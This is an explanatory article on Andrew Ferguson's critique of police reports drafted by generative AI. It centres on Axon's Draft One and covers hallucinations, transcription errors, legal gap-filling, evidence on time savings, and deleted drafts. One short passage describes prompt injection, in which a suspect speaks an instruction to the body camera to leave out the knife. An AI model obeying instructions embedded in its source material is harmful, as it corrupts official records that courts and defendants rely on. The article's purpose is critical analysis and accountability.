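# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson on police reports drafted by generative AI

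## Ferguson's argument and how an AI-assisted police report is made

A police report is an officer's official written account of an incident. In an AI-assisted report, a large language model (LLM) writes the first draft, which an officer then edits and signs. An LLM is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The most prominent US product for drafting police reports this way is Draft One, launched in April 2024 by Axon, the maker of the Taser. Draft One turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft narrative within minutes, and departments buy it to cut paperwork. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson wrote the first law review article on how AI-assisted reports might affect criminal cases.

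Ferguson is a law professor at George Washington University. GW Law's *Ferguson, Andrew* (2025) lists his earlier work, including the book *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017) and a 2012 article on whether a computer's crime forecast can help justify a police stop. He posted a draft of *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) on July 17, 2024, three months after Draft One went on sale. The *Northwestern University Law Review* published the final version on October 5, 2025.

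### Why the report carries so much weight

For many incidents, the police report is the only official account. Ferguson traces how it influences decisions on probable cause and pretrial detention, motions to exclude evidence, plea bargains and trial strategy. Mary Fan, who reviewed his draft for Jotwell in March 2025, points out that the report is among the first things a prosecutor or defense lawyer reads. It establishes early on who counts as the victim and who as the perpetrator. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group that opposes AI-drafted reports, quotes Ferguson's observation that crime data drawn from police reports can also affect property values and city budgets and stigmatize neighborhoods.

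The police report matters most in misdemeanor cases, which involve less serious crimes. A shoplifting case may produce nothing beyond the report, while a murder case also brings detectives, laboratory results and witness interviews, any of which may contradict the first officer on the scene. In KSL's *Police officers are starting to use AI chatbots to write crime reports*, Ferguson observed that the report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees in misdemeanor cases. In his article, he extends the concern to low-level felonies, where police investigate little and grand juries, the citizen panels that review charges, do little to test the evidence.

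The report's purpose comes from two legal standards, reasonable suspicion and probable cause. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that would lead a reasonable officer to suspect that person of a crime. A hunch is not enough. An arrest or a search requires probable cause, a higher standard, which means facts that make it fairly likely that the person committed a crime or that the search will turn up evidence of one.

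Both standards call for facts about the particular person and event. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines a computer model, known to be 80 percent accurate, that predicts a particular car is carrying drugs. Courts have consistently found this kind of statistical evidence, when offered by humans, too general to meet even the most permissive standard. An officer who smelled the drugs or saw them on the back seat would be in a much better position, even without a percentage to offer. Officers record such particular facts in the police report.

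### From the recording to the signature

Ferguson's article opens with a walkthrough of Draft One. Resch summarizes it most fully in *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defense lawyers named after Ferguson's term, and Axon's manuals add details.

When the officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can open Draft One. The LLM works only from the words in the transcript. *Chatbots offer cops the “ultimate out” to spin police reports, expert says* (2024) reported that Draft One uses the camera's audio and ignores its video. A nod, a clenched fist or a knife on a table therefore appears in the draft only if somebody mentions it aloud or the officer adds it.

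Next the officer chooses the type of incident from a menu. The March 2026 edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* lists twelve types, including domestic dispute, impaired driving, drug related and violent crime. The officer also picks a charge level (none, infraction, misdemeanor or felony) and indicates whether there was an arrest. Axon calls these answers "draft characteristics", which suggests that they shape the text, although the company has not published the model's instructions. If the answers do shape the text, the model starts from the legal label and the outcome and writes the story that leads up to them. An officer writing without the tool also knows how the incident ended, but now a system trained on the usual shape of such stories writes the account.

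The same answers also determine whether an officer can use Draft One. Axon's default settings block drafts for felonies and for any incident with an arrest, but each department can lift either block. A department that keeps the defaults limits Draft One to encounters where nobody lost their liberty for long. This greatly weakens Ferguson's concern, though a person who leaves with a citation may still face a misdemeanor charge.

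The officer then chooses a length, from around 200 to 800 words, and may speak or type extra details for the software to work into the narrative. Axon has expanded this step since Ferguson wrote his first draft. By the time of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), an officer could generate a report from a spoken account instead of a recording. The May 2026 revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) adds a list of AI-written suggestions, based on the transcript, for details the officer might want to supply. The officer now contributes more first-hand observation, which weakens Ferguson's argument, but the software also influences which observations seem worth contributing, which strengthens it.

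The LLM writes the narrative, by default in the first person, and leaves bracketed blanks for details missing from the audio. In a sample from Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), Officer John Smith stops a silver Toyota at Seventh and South Street and tells the driver that the reason is speeding in a school zone with a limit of 25 miles per hour. The draft then prompts the officer to insert the "method of speed determination". The model rightly leaves this blank instead of inventing a radar reading, but it is the one fact that would justify the stop. The draft supplies the legal frame, and the officer adds only a word or two. The abstract of Ferguson's 2024 draft, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, compared this to a "Mad Libs" of suspicion, after the party game in which players fill the gaps in a ready-made story. He cut the phrase from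 the published abstract.

Finally, the officer fills in the blanks, edits the text and types their name under a statement. In Axon's standard wording, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, affirms that they have reviewed the report and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection", and states that they are willing to testify. Departments can change this wording and turn on checks meant to make officers read what they sign. However, when an administrator creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, users with that role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts from them, but cannot play the recordings to check them.

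### How the tool changes the encounter

Axon also advises officers to narrate aloud on the way to a call, at the scene and while wrapping up. They should say what is happening, what they observe and what they are deciding, because more speech in the transcript makes for a fuller draft. They should also ask questions and "echo back" what people tell them, because the camera picks up the wearer's voice best. Draft One handles only English, so officers who can translate other languages should do so aloud.

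In Resch's reading of the article, this advice shows the technology changing police behavior, as officers learn to work in ways that suit the transcription. For example, if a driver mumbles "I had one earlier" and the officer repeats, "So you've been drinking tonight," the transcript holds two versions of the answer, and the officer's is clearer. Narration raises a similar problem, because an officer who announces that a man looks nervous and keeps touching his waistband is speaking partly to the future reader of the report.

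Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, sees the same habit as a benefit. In Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), he argued that officers now verbalize their observations and that reports are more accurate as a result. He has a point, because lawyers can compare a remark made at the scene with the video of that moment, which they can't do with a memory typed up at the end of a shift. But the comparison only helps if somebody watches the video, and Collier offered no measurements to support his impression.

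Ferguson also argues that AI-drafted reports could affect the decision to arrest. By Fan's account, he treats the tedium of writing reports as a check on police power, because an officer facing an hour of paperwork over a trivial offense has a reason to let it go. Faster reports would weaken that reason. This part of the argument depends on Draft One saving time. Axon advertises that it cuts writing time in half, but the evidence is mixed. According to the Daily Press, a 2024 study from the University of South Carolina found no effect on the time it took to write a report, while a 2025 follow-up found that patrol officers and supervisors saw improvements in both time and quality. The time officers expect to spend may matter more here than the time they actually spend, since they decide whether to arrest before they write the report.

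### The product, its rivals and its spread

Draft One first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A later, undated article from Voice Media Group said it used the successor model, GPT-4o. In August, Stanley (2026) wrote for the ACLU in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that outsiders know little about which models Axon uses, how it has trained them further or what instructions it gives them. He added that the models are most likely changing. Error rates from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to Draft One's error rate in late 2026, which could be higher or lower.

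Other companies have since entered the market. In January 2025 the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing, named two vendors, Axon and Truleo. Truleo's product, Field Notes, runs on an Amazon service. By August 2026 Motorola was also selling a report writer, and Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence* (2026) described trials of another competitor, Code Four. Stanley judged that Draft One still appeared to dominate. The products work differently, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains. Some have the officer type in the relevant facts, some interview the officer aloud, and some that start from body-camera recordings analyze the video as well as the sound. Ferguson's objections fit Draft One best, because a system that makes the officer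 answer questions about the stop leaves more of the explaining to the officer.

Police Magazine reported at the launch that Draft One worked with the cameras and evidence storage Axon's customers already had, which gave it a ready market. In August 2024, Murphy and O'Brien's *Cops are using AI to write reports* (2024) found it in only a handful of departments, with no common rule. Oklahoma City restricted its use, while Lafayette, Indiana, allowed it for any kind of case. By July 2025, the digital rights group EFF had collected records from dozens of agencies that used it. In January 2026, Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reported on pilots of such tools from California to Hawaii, including one in San Francisco that limited Draft One to citations and lower-level cases. In September, KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026)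 still described the number of Michigan departments using AI for reports as small but growing. None of these accounts gives a national total, but they are consistent with a technology that is spreading steadily and is still far from universal.

### What "generative suspicion" means

Ferguson's central claim is that the traditional standards of reasonable suspicion, probable cause and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which have rested on narratives that officers wrote, "are now being replaced by AI-generative suspicion". He reasons roughly that the state may stop, arrest or search a person only on particular facts, which prosecutors and judges usually learn from the officer's narrative. With Draft One, a model composes that narrative by predicting how it should read, and the officer corrects it. The officials who are supposed to test the officer's suspicion then test a text whose emphasis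 and wording came partly from the model.

Ferguson also argues that AI makes mistakes, but better microphones and models could fix those without solving the problem of generative suspicion. Suppose an officer stopped a driver on a hunch and would have struggled to explain why if writing the report from scratch. Draft One offers a sensible account assembled from things people said during the stop. The officer reads it, finds nothing untrue and signs. Every sentence may be correct, but the report no longer gives the court evidence that the officer had those grounds in mind when deciding to stop the driver.

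The idea extends Ferguson's earlier work on predictive policing. Replying to his 2012 article, Arcila (2014), in *Nuance, Technology, and the Fourth Amendment*, agreed that predictive policing would enter the law of searches and seizures and alter judgments of reasonable suspicion. In predictive policing, the prediction comes before the stop, and a court can ask how reliable it was. In an AI-assisted report, the prediction comes afterward and looks like ordinary prose, so a judge may not notice that there is a prediction to question.

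"Replaced" is nonetheless too strong a word for what has happened to the law. Courts judge a stop by what the officer knew at the time, and no later document can add to that. The standards are the same as they were in 2023. But Draft One can change the evidence a court uses to decide whether an officer met them, so the claim is stronger when the report is all that anyone reads than when the lawyers watch the video.

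Fan notes that officers were copying and pasting stock language long before Draft One, often changing little beyond the names and dates, and Ferguson concedes that much report-writing already consists of filling in forms. If so, courts have been accepting generic suspicion for years, and AI drafting changes less than a contrast between machine prose and careful human testimony would suggest. It still makes a difference when a defense lawyer asks why a stock phrase is in the report, because an officer who pasted it in chose it, while an officer who found it in the AI's draft may only be able to say that it seemed right.

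## How errors enter the draft and whether officers catch them

Wording that seems right to the officer can still be false. Ferguson describes several ways errors get into a draft. Some come from the text the model learned from or the instructions its vendor gave it. Others come from a bad transcript or enter when the model turns a transcript into a story. The main safeguard against all of them is the officer who reads the draft before signing.

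### Training data and hidden instructions

Developers train an LLM on a vast quantity of internet text, then refine it on more specialized material, in this case about police reports. In Resch's account, Ferguson argues that the choice of material determines which incidents the model handles well. A system trained mostly on urban shoplifting reports may leave out the medical details that an assault case needs. Ferguson also gives the example of a tourist in Yellowstone National Park who violated federal wildlife law by handling a bison calf, which led to the calf's death. A model refined only on city and suburban reports might name the wrong offense or omit a fact that the federal rule requires.

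The bison example is probably weaker than it looks. General-purpose models were trained on a lot of text about national parks and wildlife law, and a ranger who knows a case is unusual has good reason to read the draft closely. Errors seem more dangerous in reports on routine stops, because a wrong sentence there looks like the sentences such reports usually contain.

Vendors also give the model standing instructions, or prompts, that the officer never sees. According to Resch, these systems replace some words with "more objective" alternatives, so the language people used at the scene may never reach the official record. Ferguson wants these choices disclosed. In a sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, a driver let off with a warning "expressed appreciation" and promised that he "would adhere to the speed limit in the future", wording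 few drivers would use. The paraphrase is harmless there, but suppose a suspect says, "I guess I was kind of mad," and the draft has him stating that he was angry. The draft leaves out his hesitation, and a prosecutor reads something closer to an admission.

Officers have always put what people say into the language of police reports, but a vendor's hidden instruction changes the wording of reports in every department that uses the product.

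Stanley adds that a vendor that sells other police technology may benefit if reports leave that technology out or show it in a good light, and that it could train its model accordingly. He points to Vigilant Solutions, a license-plate-reader company whose contract to share scans with the federal immigration agency ICE caused a controversy in California, where the law bans sharing residents' location information with ICE. Axon makes both the Taser and Draft One, so its software may draft the account of an incident in which its own weapon failed or hurt someone. Stanley has identified an incentive, not evidence that Axon has acted on it. If Axon allowed it, outsiders could test for such a bias by running the same transcript through Draft One with the product names changed.

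### Transcription and hallucination

The ACLU cites customer reports that Axon's product does worse with body-camera audio of long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and when there is loud noise or radio chatter. Those conditions are common in police work, and a chase is more likely than a parking complaint to end in a disputed case. In its white paper, the ACLU also points out that speech recognition is itself a form of AI that sometimes produces words no one said, and that the LLM's own errors may compound the mistakes in the transcript. If the software transcribes "I didn't hit him" as "I did hit him", the LLM receives a confession with no sign that it is an error.

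Research cited by Resch found that speech recognition is also less accurate for African American Vernacular English, and attributed the gap to a shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data. In that dialect, "he be carrying" means that a man habitually carries a gun, while "he's carrying" means that he has one on him now. A draft that changed the first phrase to the second could help justify frisking him.

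Translation can introduce more errors. Resch cites a December 2024 US Justice Department report, which warned that a tool calibrated for American English may misrender Mexican Spanish or Haitian Creole. Draft One handles only English, so it depends on the officer's spoken translation. A fluent speaker could check that translation against the original words on the recording, but a smooth English draft gives no one a reason to do so.

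In the best-known error, from December 2025, an officer's body camera in Heber City, Utah, picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing on a television in the background, and the department's AI software wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) relayed the story from a local station, FOX 13. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), an essay on the technology blog SmarterArticles, adds that the station attributed the report to Draft One, which the department was testing alongside Code Four.

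The software failed to separate a television from the people in the room. People tend to call this a hallucination, but the film's dialogue was in the audio. A line from a police drama, such as "Put the gun down," could cause the same confusion without being obviously absurd. Heber City's police noticed the frog error and kept using AI, with more review. That is mildly reassuring about review, but almost anyone would have noticed this error, and a single anecdote gives no error rate.

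A hallucination is a plausible statement that nothing in the input supports. Because an LLM predicts likely text, it can produce a false sentence where the transcript is sparse or unclear, and that sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Resch notes that the same input can also produce different output on different runs, so an error-free draft in a trial doesn't guarantee one in actual use.

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a serious error that Australia's ABC News reported in October. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Guns and threats often appear together in police reports, so the error fits a system that predicts typical stories, though this example alone can't establish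 the cause. The police were testing the tool on a past case and caught the mistake. In a live case, the same sentence could have influenced the charge or the bail decision.

Resch also suggests that a suspect could try to alter the report by speaking an instruction to the camera, such as an order to leave out the knife. This technique, called prompt injection, could work because an LLM receives both its instructions and its source material as text and can confuse the two. Resch's evidence comes from researchers' tests on AI systems, not from a police report.

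### Turning a transcript into a story

Turning even a perfect transcript into a report would require many choices. People at a roadside interrupt one another, change the subject and act without speaking, but a report needs a structure, with a reason for the stop, a series of events and an outcome. Ferguson's remaining technical concerns are about how the software builds that narrative.

Timing is difficult for the model because a transcript doesn't record when silent acts happened. If somebody opens a door or reaches into a pocket between two remarks, the model has to guess where the act belongs. Axon evidently knows about this risk, since its quality survey for officers, which Resch quotes, lists "Incorrect Timelines" and "False Statements" among the faults they can report.

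Factual gap-filling occurs when the draft includes events or details that the recording does not establish. The less information the model receives, the more it has to fill in. Techdirt's *ChatGPT Is Pitching In To Help Federal Officers Misrepresent Confrontations With Protesters* reports an extreme case from the Chicago area, in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to compile a narrative for a report. US District Judge Sara Ellis saw this on body-camera video and wrote, in a footnote to a 223-page opinion, that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She was right to be cautious, since agents can misdescribe events without software. Draft One, by contrast, has far fewer gaps to fill because it starts from a full transcript.

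Legal gap-filling is subtler, because the draft can stay close to the facts while its wording makes the encounter appear to meet a legal standard. In her Jotwell review, Fan warns that predicted details could cover up a lack of probable cause. Suppose an officer says on the recording that a man "walked off when he saw me", and the draft reads "the subject fled upon observing police". Courts treat headlong flight as a strong reason for suspicion and walking away as a much weaker one. The officer may accept the change as ordinary police language without noticing that it strengthens the case.

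### An invented traffic stop

In an invented example, an officer pulls over a car at night for a broken taillight and has no evidence of any other crime. His camera records him asking, "Can I take a look in the back?" A truck passes, and for twelve seconds the audio contains only engine noise. Then the driver says, "Yeah, okay, go ahead," and the officer says, "What's in the bag?" The bag contains illegal pills.

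The software has only those three remarks to work from. It writes: "The driver gave consent to search the vehicle. I then opened the rear door and located a bag containing pills."

Nothing in the audio supports the word "then". The officer may have waited for an answer, or he may have opened the door while the truck was passing, in which case he was already leaning into the back seat when the driver spoke.

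The case depends on whether the driver agreed before the officer opened the door. To search a car without a warrant, an officer usually needs either probable cause or the driver's voluntary consent, and a broken taillight gives no reason to look for drugs. If the driver agreed first, the search was probably lawful and the prosecution can use the pills. If the officer opened the door first, he began the search without consent, and the driver's later "go ahead" looks more like giving in to a search already under way. A court could well exclude the pills, leaving only the taillight violation.

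The model will tend to put consent before the search, because officers write reports partly to justify their searches, and the reports it learns from will usually put events in that order. Draft One's bracketed blanks may not help, because they mark missing details, and a sentence that puts consent first looks complete. The officer remembers asking, hearing yes and finding the bag, but not exactly when he touched the door, and nothing in the draft prompts him to think about it.

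An officer writing without AI could make the same mistake, or lie, though he would have to choose an order himself. In either case the video might settle the matter in seconds.

### Officer review

Police departments answer these concerns by pointing to the officer's responsibility for the report. In Voice Media Group's article on Colorado departments, a Boulder police spokesperson said every report is still "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it. In Aurora, officers typically paste the draft into a Word document and revise it there before moving it to the department's records system.

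Officers have reason to check the draft because they are responsible for the report, but they may skip the check because the tool is convenient. Ferguson told the Associated Press that he feared the technology's ease would make officers "sort of less careful". Axon replied that it has more control over the model than an ordinary ChatGPT user does, and that it has turned down the model's "creativity".

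Engineers usually call this kind of setting temperature. It controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Turning it down should reduce odd inventions, but it also pushes the model toward the most typical sentence. In the invented stop, the typical sentence was unsupported, so a lower setting could make that error more likely. It also wouldn't stop the software from treating a film as part of the scene.

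Departments can also require officers to write a minimum share of the report. In Warren, Michigan, according to Fradella and White, officers piloting Draft One had to write as little as 10 percent of the narrative themselves. In a 400-word report, that is 40 words, which an officer might reach just by filling in the bracketed blanks. Meeting the minimum does not show that the other 360 words are true.

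Another check plants a nonsensical sentence in the draft, which the officer must find and delete before filing. Resch repeats Ferguson's example, in which an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The feature is optional, and Westword (2025) reported that not every department uses it. It should catch an officer who signs without reading anything. But anyone could spot the planted sentence without having been at the scene, so an officer can delete it without comparing the rest of the draft with what happened.

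The errors that matter most are subtle. SmarterArticles contrasts a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband with one who reached "into" it. The first is ambiguous, while the second suggests he was going for a gun. An officer needs a precise memory or the recording to catch such a change, and Axon's default permissions for new user roles don't include playing recordings.

### What the studies found

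The most direct evidence on the quality of finished reports comes from a study that Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, published with colleagues in May 2026. SmarterArticles gives its title as *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*. The researchers recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, and gave them 80 reports to rate on clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, but the researchers didn't tell the reviewers which ones.

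The AI-assisted reports had longer words and were harder to read. The researchers found no reliable difference in overall quality, but the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. By Adams's estimate, which the ACLU quotes, using AI moved a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, a moderate drop of about a third of a standard deviation. The reviewers did no better than chance when asked which reports involved AI.

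The accuracy result needs some caution. Its p-value was .038, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time. But the reviewers rated five qualities, and if the researchers tested each one separately without adjustment, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck would be about one in six, assuming the ratings were independent. Adams also describes the measure as "perceived accuracy". The reviewers rated how accurate a report appeared, which is different from checking it against the video. A reviewer might doubt a true report because its prose is stiff, or accept a false sentence because it reads well.

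The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced police managers aren't fooled, which seems too generous. The managers gave one group of reports lower marks on average, but that doesn't mean they could find the false sentence in any particular report. Their failure to recognize AI-assisted reports is more useful to know, because a supervisor can't pick those reports out for extra checking unless the officer or the software labels them.

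Developers have produced more favorable evidence. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that drafts reports from imperfect transcripts, and police officers rated its drafts an average of 4.46 out of 5. The paper also describes a double-blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, written with and without the system, on qualities that included completeness, neutrality, terminology and coherence. A report could do well on all of these qualities and still wrongly place the driver's consent before the search.

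Fradella and White, who study how courtroom evidence rules apply to new technologies, call the early evidence on AI report writing unpromising. They conclude from the research so far that AI can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts. This refutes the idea that an officer's signature guarantees accuracy, but it doesn't establish that AI-assisted reports contain more errors than other reports. To find out, researchers would need to compare both kinds with the video, sentence by sentence, and count the errors that matter legally. They would also need to know who wrote what, and the EFF found that it is often impossible to tell the AI's text from the officer's.

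### Compared with reports written by people

Reports that officers write without AI are imperfect too. Green (2025), in *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a brief for prosecutors on which Ferguson commented, criticizes the technology but recognizes that it might reduce omissions and delays in those reports. A recording can preserve details that an officer forgets. In Murphy and O'Brien's article, an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, praised a draft as "100% accurate" and said that it included a fact he hadn't remembered. But an officer who has forgotten part of an incident, as he had, is poorly placed to certify that every detail is right.

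An officer's mistakes can be easier to spot than an LLM's. SmarterArticles observes that a tired officer leaves gaps, contradictions and phrases such as "I believe" or "it appeared that", which show a reader where the account is uncertain. An LLM tends to write its guesses in the same confident tone as everything else. Although some officers also write confidently about things they barely saw, a defense lawyer loses a useful clue when the hesitations disappear.

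Human errors also vary from one officer to the next. Fradella and White say hundreds of US departments use Draft One. If its model tends to write that consent came before a search, even when it came after, the same mistake could appear in reports from all of them, and supervisors who see that order in every report will have little reason to question it.

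## Authorship, accountability and the record of who wrote what

Better models may remove many of these errors, but Ferguson thinks it would still matter who wrote the report. In the theoretical part of his article, he explains why by contrasting two views of what a police report is for.

### Two views of the police report

On the instrumental view, a police report is a tool for recording and passing on the basic facts of a case. A prosecutor needs to know who did what, where and when, and doesn't much care who wrote the sentences. This view has considerable merit. Departments hire officers to handle emergencies, and many officers write badly. A burglary victim is better off if software helps the officer record all the stolen property than if the officer forgets half of it. An officer with strong grounds for a stop may explain them badly, while a colleague with weak grounds writes persuasively,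 so a tool that evens out writing skill could make reports fairer. The officer also still vouches for the report by signing it.

On the accountability view, writing the report also makes officers justify and answer for their use of police power. American officers make most stops without asking permission and explain them afterward, usually in the report. ACLU of Missouri's *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias* argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the limits of their authority, and that supervisors read those reasons to find officers who don't know or don't follow those limits.

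Even a perfectly accurate draft could be a loss on this view. For example, a new officer pats down a man on the street, which he may do only if he reasonably suspects that the man is armed and dangerous. If he wrote the report himself, he would put, "It was cold and he had his hands in his pockets, so I frisked him," and his sergeant would see that he doesn't understand the rule. But the body camera also recorded a dispatcher's warning about an armed robbery two streets away, by someone in a similar coat. The officer heard the warning but gave it no thought. Draft One correctly includes it, so the report is true, complete and legally adequate, and the sergeant approves it without noticing the officer's misunderstanding. A week later, the officer frisks someone else for having his hands in his pockets, with no robbery nearby to justify it.

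A court might well uphold the first frisk, because judges generally ask what the known facts would suggest to a reasonable officer, not what this officer was thinking. So the harm in the example is more to supervision and training than to the outcome of the case. Officers who write without AI can also think up better reasons afterward. In her review for Jotwell, Fan calls Ferguson's case for the labor of authorship compelling but theoretical, which seems right. Showing how much the writing restrains officers would require comparing later stops by officers who write their own reports with stops by those who don't.

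### Paperwork as a restraint on arrests

Ferguson's argument that tedious paperwork discourages petty arrests does not depend on the officer reflecting while writing. The incentive is plausible but a crude safeguard, because the same tedium discourages an officer from writing up a domestic dispute that the victim badly wants on record. Writing the narrative is also only part of the work of an arrest, along with transporting and booking the suspect, so the argument matters only if Draft One saves a lot of time.

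Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024) reported Axon's launch claim that the tool saves each officer roughly one hour per day, which would give a department an extra eight-hour shift for every eight officers using it. Axon's publicity also quoted an officer at a department testing the product who said it cut report-writing time by 82 percent.

### What the time studies found

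Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested that claim in a randomized trial at the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department. They trained 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and had 43 others write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each report. The researchers published their hypothesis and method before collecting data, which kept them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

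Across 755 reports, they found no significant time saving, but their main analysis is weak by itself. It estimated that Draft One saved about 30 minutes per report, against a control average of 111 minutes, with a margin of error from a saving of about 107 minutes to a loss of about 48. A few reports had extremely long durations, perhaps because officers left them open while answering other calls, and these distorted the average.

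The additional analyses are more informative. When the researchers dropped the longest 5 percent of reports, the control average fell to 47 minutes and reports in the Draft One group took about 3 minutes longer. The margin of error allows a saving of at most about 4 minutes. An analysis that kept every report but measured proportional change is consistent with a saving of up to about 20 percent. A comparison using a year of data and 6,084 reports also found no significant effect. The trial therefore rules out a saving anywhere near 82 percent in Manchester, but not a modest one.

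Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons why Draft One may not save officers much time. Many officers already use templates for common calls, and filling in Draft One's blanks may not be much quicker. Much of a report is also data entry that the software doesn't do, with a separate record for each witness, suspect, weapon or bag of drugs.

Anchorage police reached a similar conclusion without an experiment. They used Draft One in a free three-month trial that ended in late November 2024, then declined to buy it. Early (2024) reported in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* that Deputy Chief Gina Burington told the city's Assembly the department had hoped for significant savings and hadn't found them. Officers spent much of the time they gained reviewing the drafts, and they had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

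Other departments report large time savings. KQED reported that Campbell, California, said it saved about 50 hours in the first month, and that reports in Fort Collins, Colorado, took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. Axon (2025) reported that report times fell from 24.6 minutes to 9.46 at the Leon County sheriff's office, and that 26 officers in Boulder saved 30 minutes per report. Axon gave the Fort Collins saving as 67 percent, but Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* found the company advertising it as 82 percent.

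These departments' results may differ from the Manchester trial's because officers choose when to use the tool. If they use it for simple incidents and write the complicated reports themselves, the AI-assisted reports will look quick even if the software saves no time. Officers in some departments may also review their drafts less carefully than those in Anchorage did, which would save time but weaken the main safeguard against errors. Differences in timing method are a less likely explanation. Even if the departments timed only the narrative, while the trial timed the whole report, saving 15 minutes on the narrative should also shorten the whole report by 15 minutes, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 minutes.

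The trial used an early version of the product in one mid-sized department in spring 2024. Later versions could do better, but independent research has not yet shown that they do. In a summary that the ACLU quoted in 2026, Adams cited a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, and he wrote that no independent evaluation supported the vendors' claims. Fradella and White reached the same conclusion in December 2026.

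The favorable University of South Carolina follow-up that the Daily Press cited was an opinion survey. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48 percent said it saved them time, although measured times had shown no reliable difference. As a group, users rated its effect on speed about the same as non-users did.

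Part of Ferguson's argument remains plausible given that survey, because the paperwork an officer expects influences his decision to arrest someone. Still, about half the users noticed no time savings, and none of these studies measured arrests. The best current evidence makes a surge in petty arrests unlikely.

It also undermines the main reason for buying the product. If Draft One saves as much time as Axon says, Ferguson's concern about arrests is serious. If it saves little, a department gets little for its money, and accountability still suffers because the software still composes the first account. Adams and colleagues suggest that departments might gain elsewhere, for instance if sergeants send fewer reports back for revision. That could be a bad sign for accountability, since a sergeant who returns a report is asking the officer to explain himself.

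### Boilerplate and the first draft

The accountability view assumes that officers explain themselves when they write. Fan's point about copied text challenges this, because an officer who pastes in a stock narrative has not reflected on his authority either. The Manchester researchers' remark about templates supports her point, since it implies that Draft One may replace one way of filling in blanks with another.

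In Fan's account, Ferguson's answer concerns who is responsible for the first draft. An officer who reuses a paragraph still has to decide that the current stop resembles the earlier one. With Draft One, the software first selects the facts and words, and the officer only decides whether to object. When a text already looks finished, people tend to leave in things they would have written differently from scratch.

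This answer works better for some reports than for others. Choosing a template for a stolen bicycle report involves no judgment worth protecting. But the wording of a report on a search or a use of force is part of the justification, and a department could reasonably require officers to write that passage themselves. Copying is also easier for anyone checking up on the police to spot, because identical paragraphs appear in many reports, whereas an LLM can phrase the same stock reason differently each time.

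### Unmarked and deleted drafts

Other people need to know that the software wrote the first draft, regardless of who should answer for it. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, a late 2025 essay for The Conversation, Ferguson wrote that police chiefs using Draft One did not know which reports came from AI because officers were pasting its text into reports they presented as their own. He also cited a news investigation that found that Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins had deliberately turned off the product's transparency defaults. Officers still had to sign an acknowledgment inside Axon's system, but Resch explains that nothing required the acknowledgment to appear in the report that reached a court.

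A standard disclosure in each report makes it easier to find AI-drafted reports when outsiders ask for them. Lafayette's police told the EFF that they could not produce a list of reports made with Draft One because "They are not searchable." The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

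Axon could identify AI-assisted reports when some of its customers could not. When a Politico reporter requested such reports from the police in Frederick, Colorado, an Axon representative first explained that the software had no filter for them. The company then exported the list from its internal tracking and later provided code so the department could do the same.

Even a report known to have been drafted with AI doesn't show which words the software wrote. The EFF's investigation, published in July 2025, found that Axon's Draft One did not save its drafts. An officer copied the text into the department's records system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said at a recorded roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys'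 offices. In December 2025, the EFF pointed out that an officer caught in a contradiction could blame the AI, and nobody would have the draft to disprove it.

One of Axon's directors replied by comparing Draft One with a word processor, arguing that no one requires an officer to save every version of a report while typing it, so keeping only the final report follows long-standing practice. The company also points to its audit log as the main way to check how officers use the product.

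The comparison with a word processor is fair for the officer's own revisions, since nobody needs a record of every small edit, but it doesn't fit the first draft, which comes from a different author. The EFF argues on this ground that the draft and the edited report are two records. Nobody can reliably recreate the draft from the recording later, because the output can vary between runs and Axon may have replaced the model by then.

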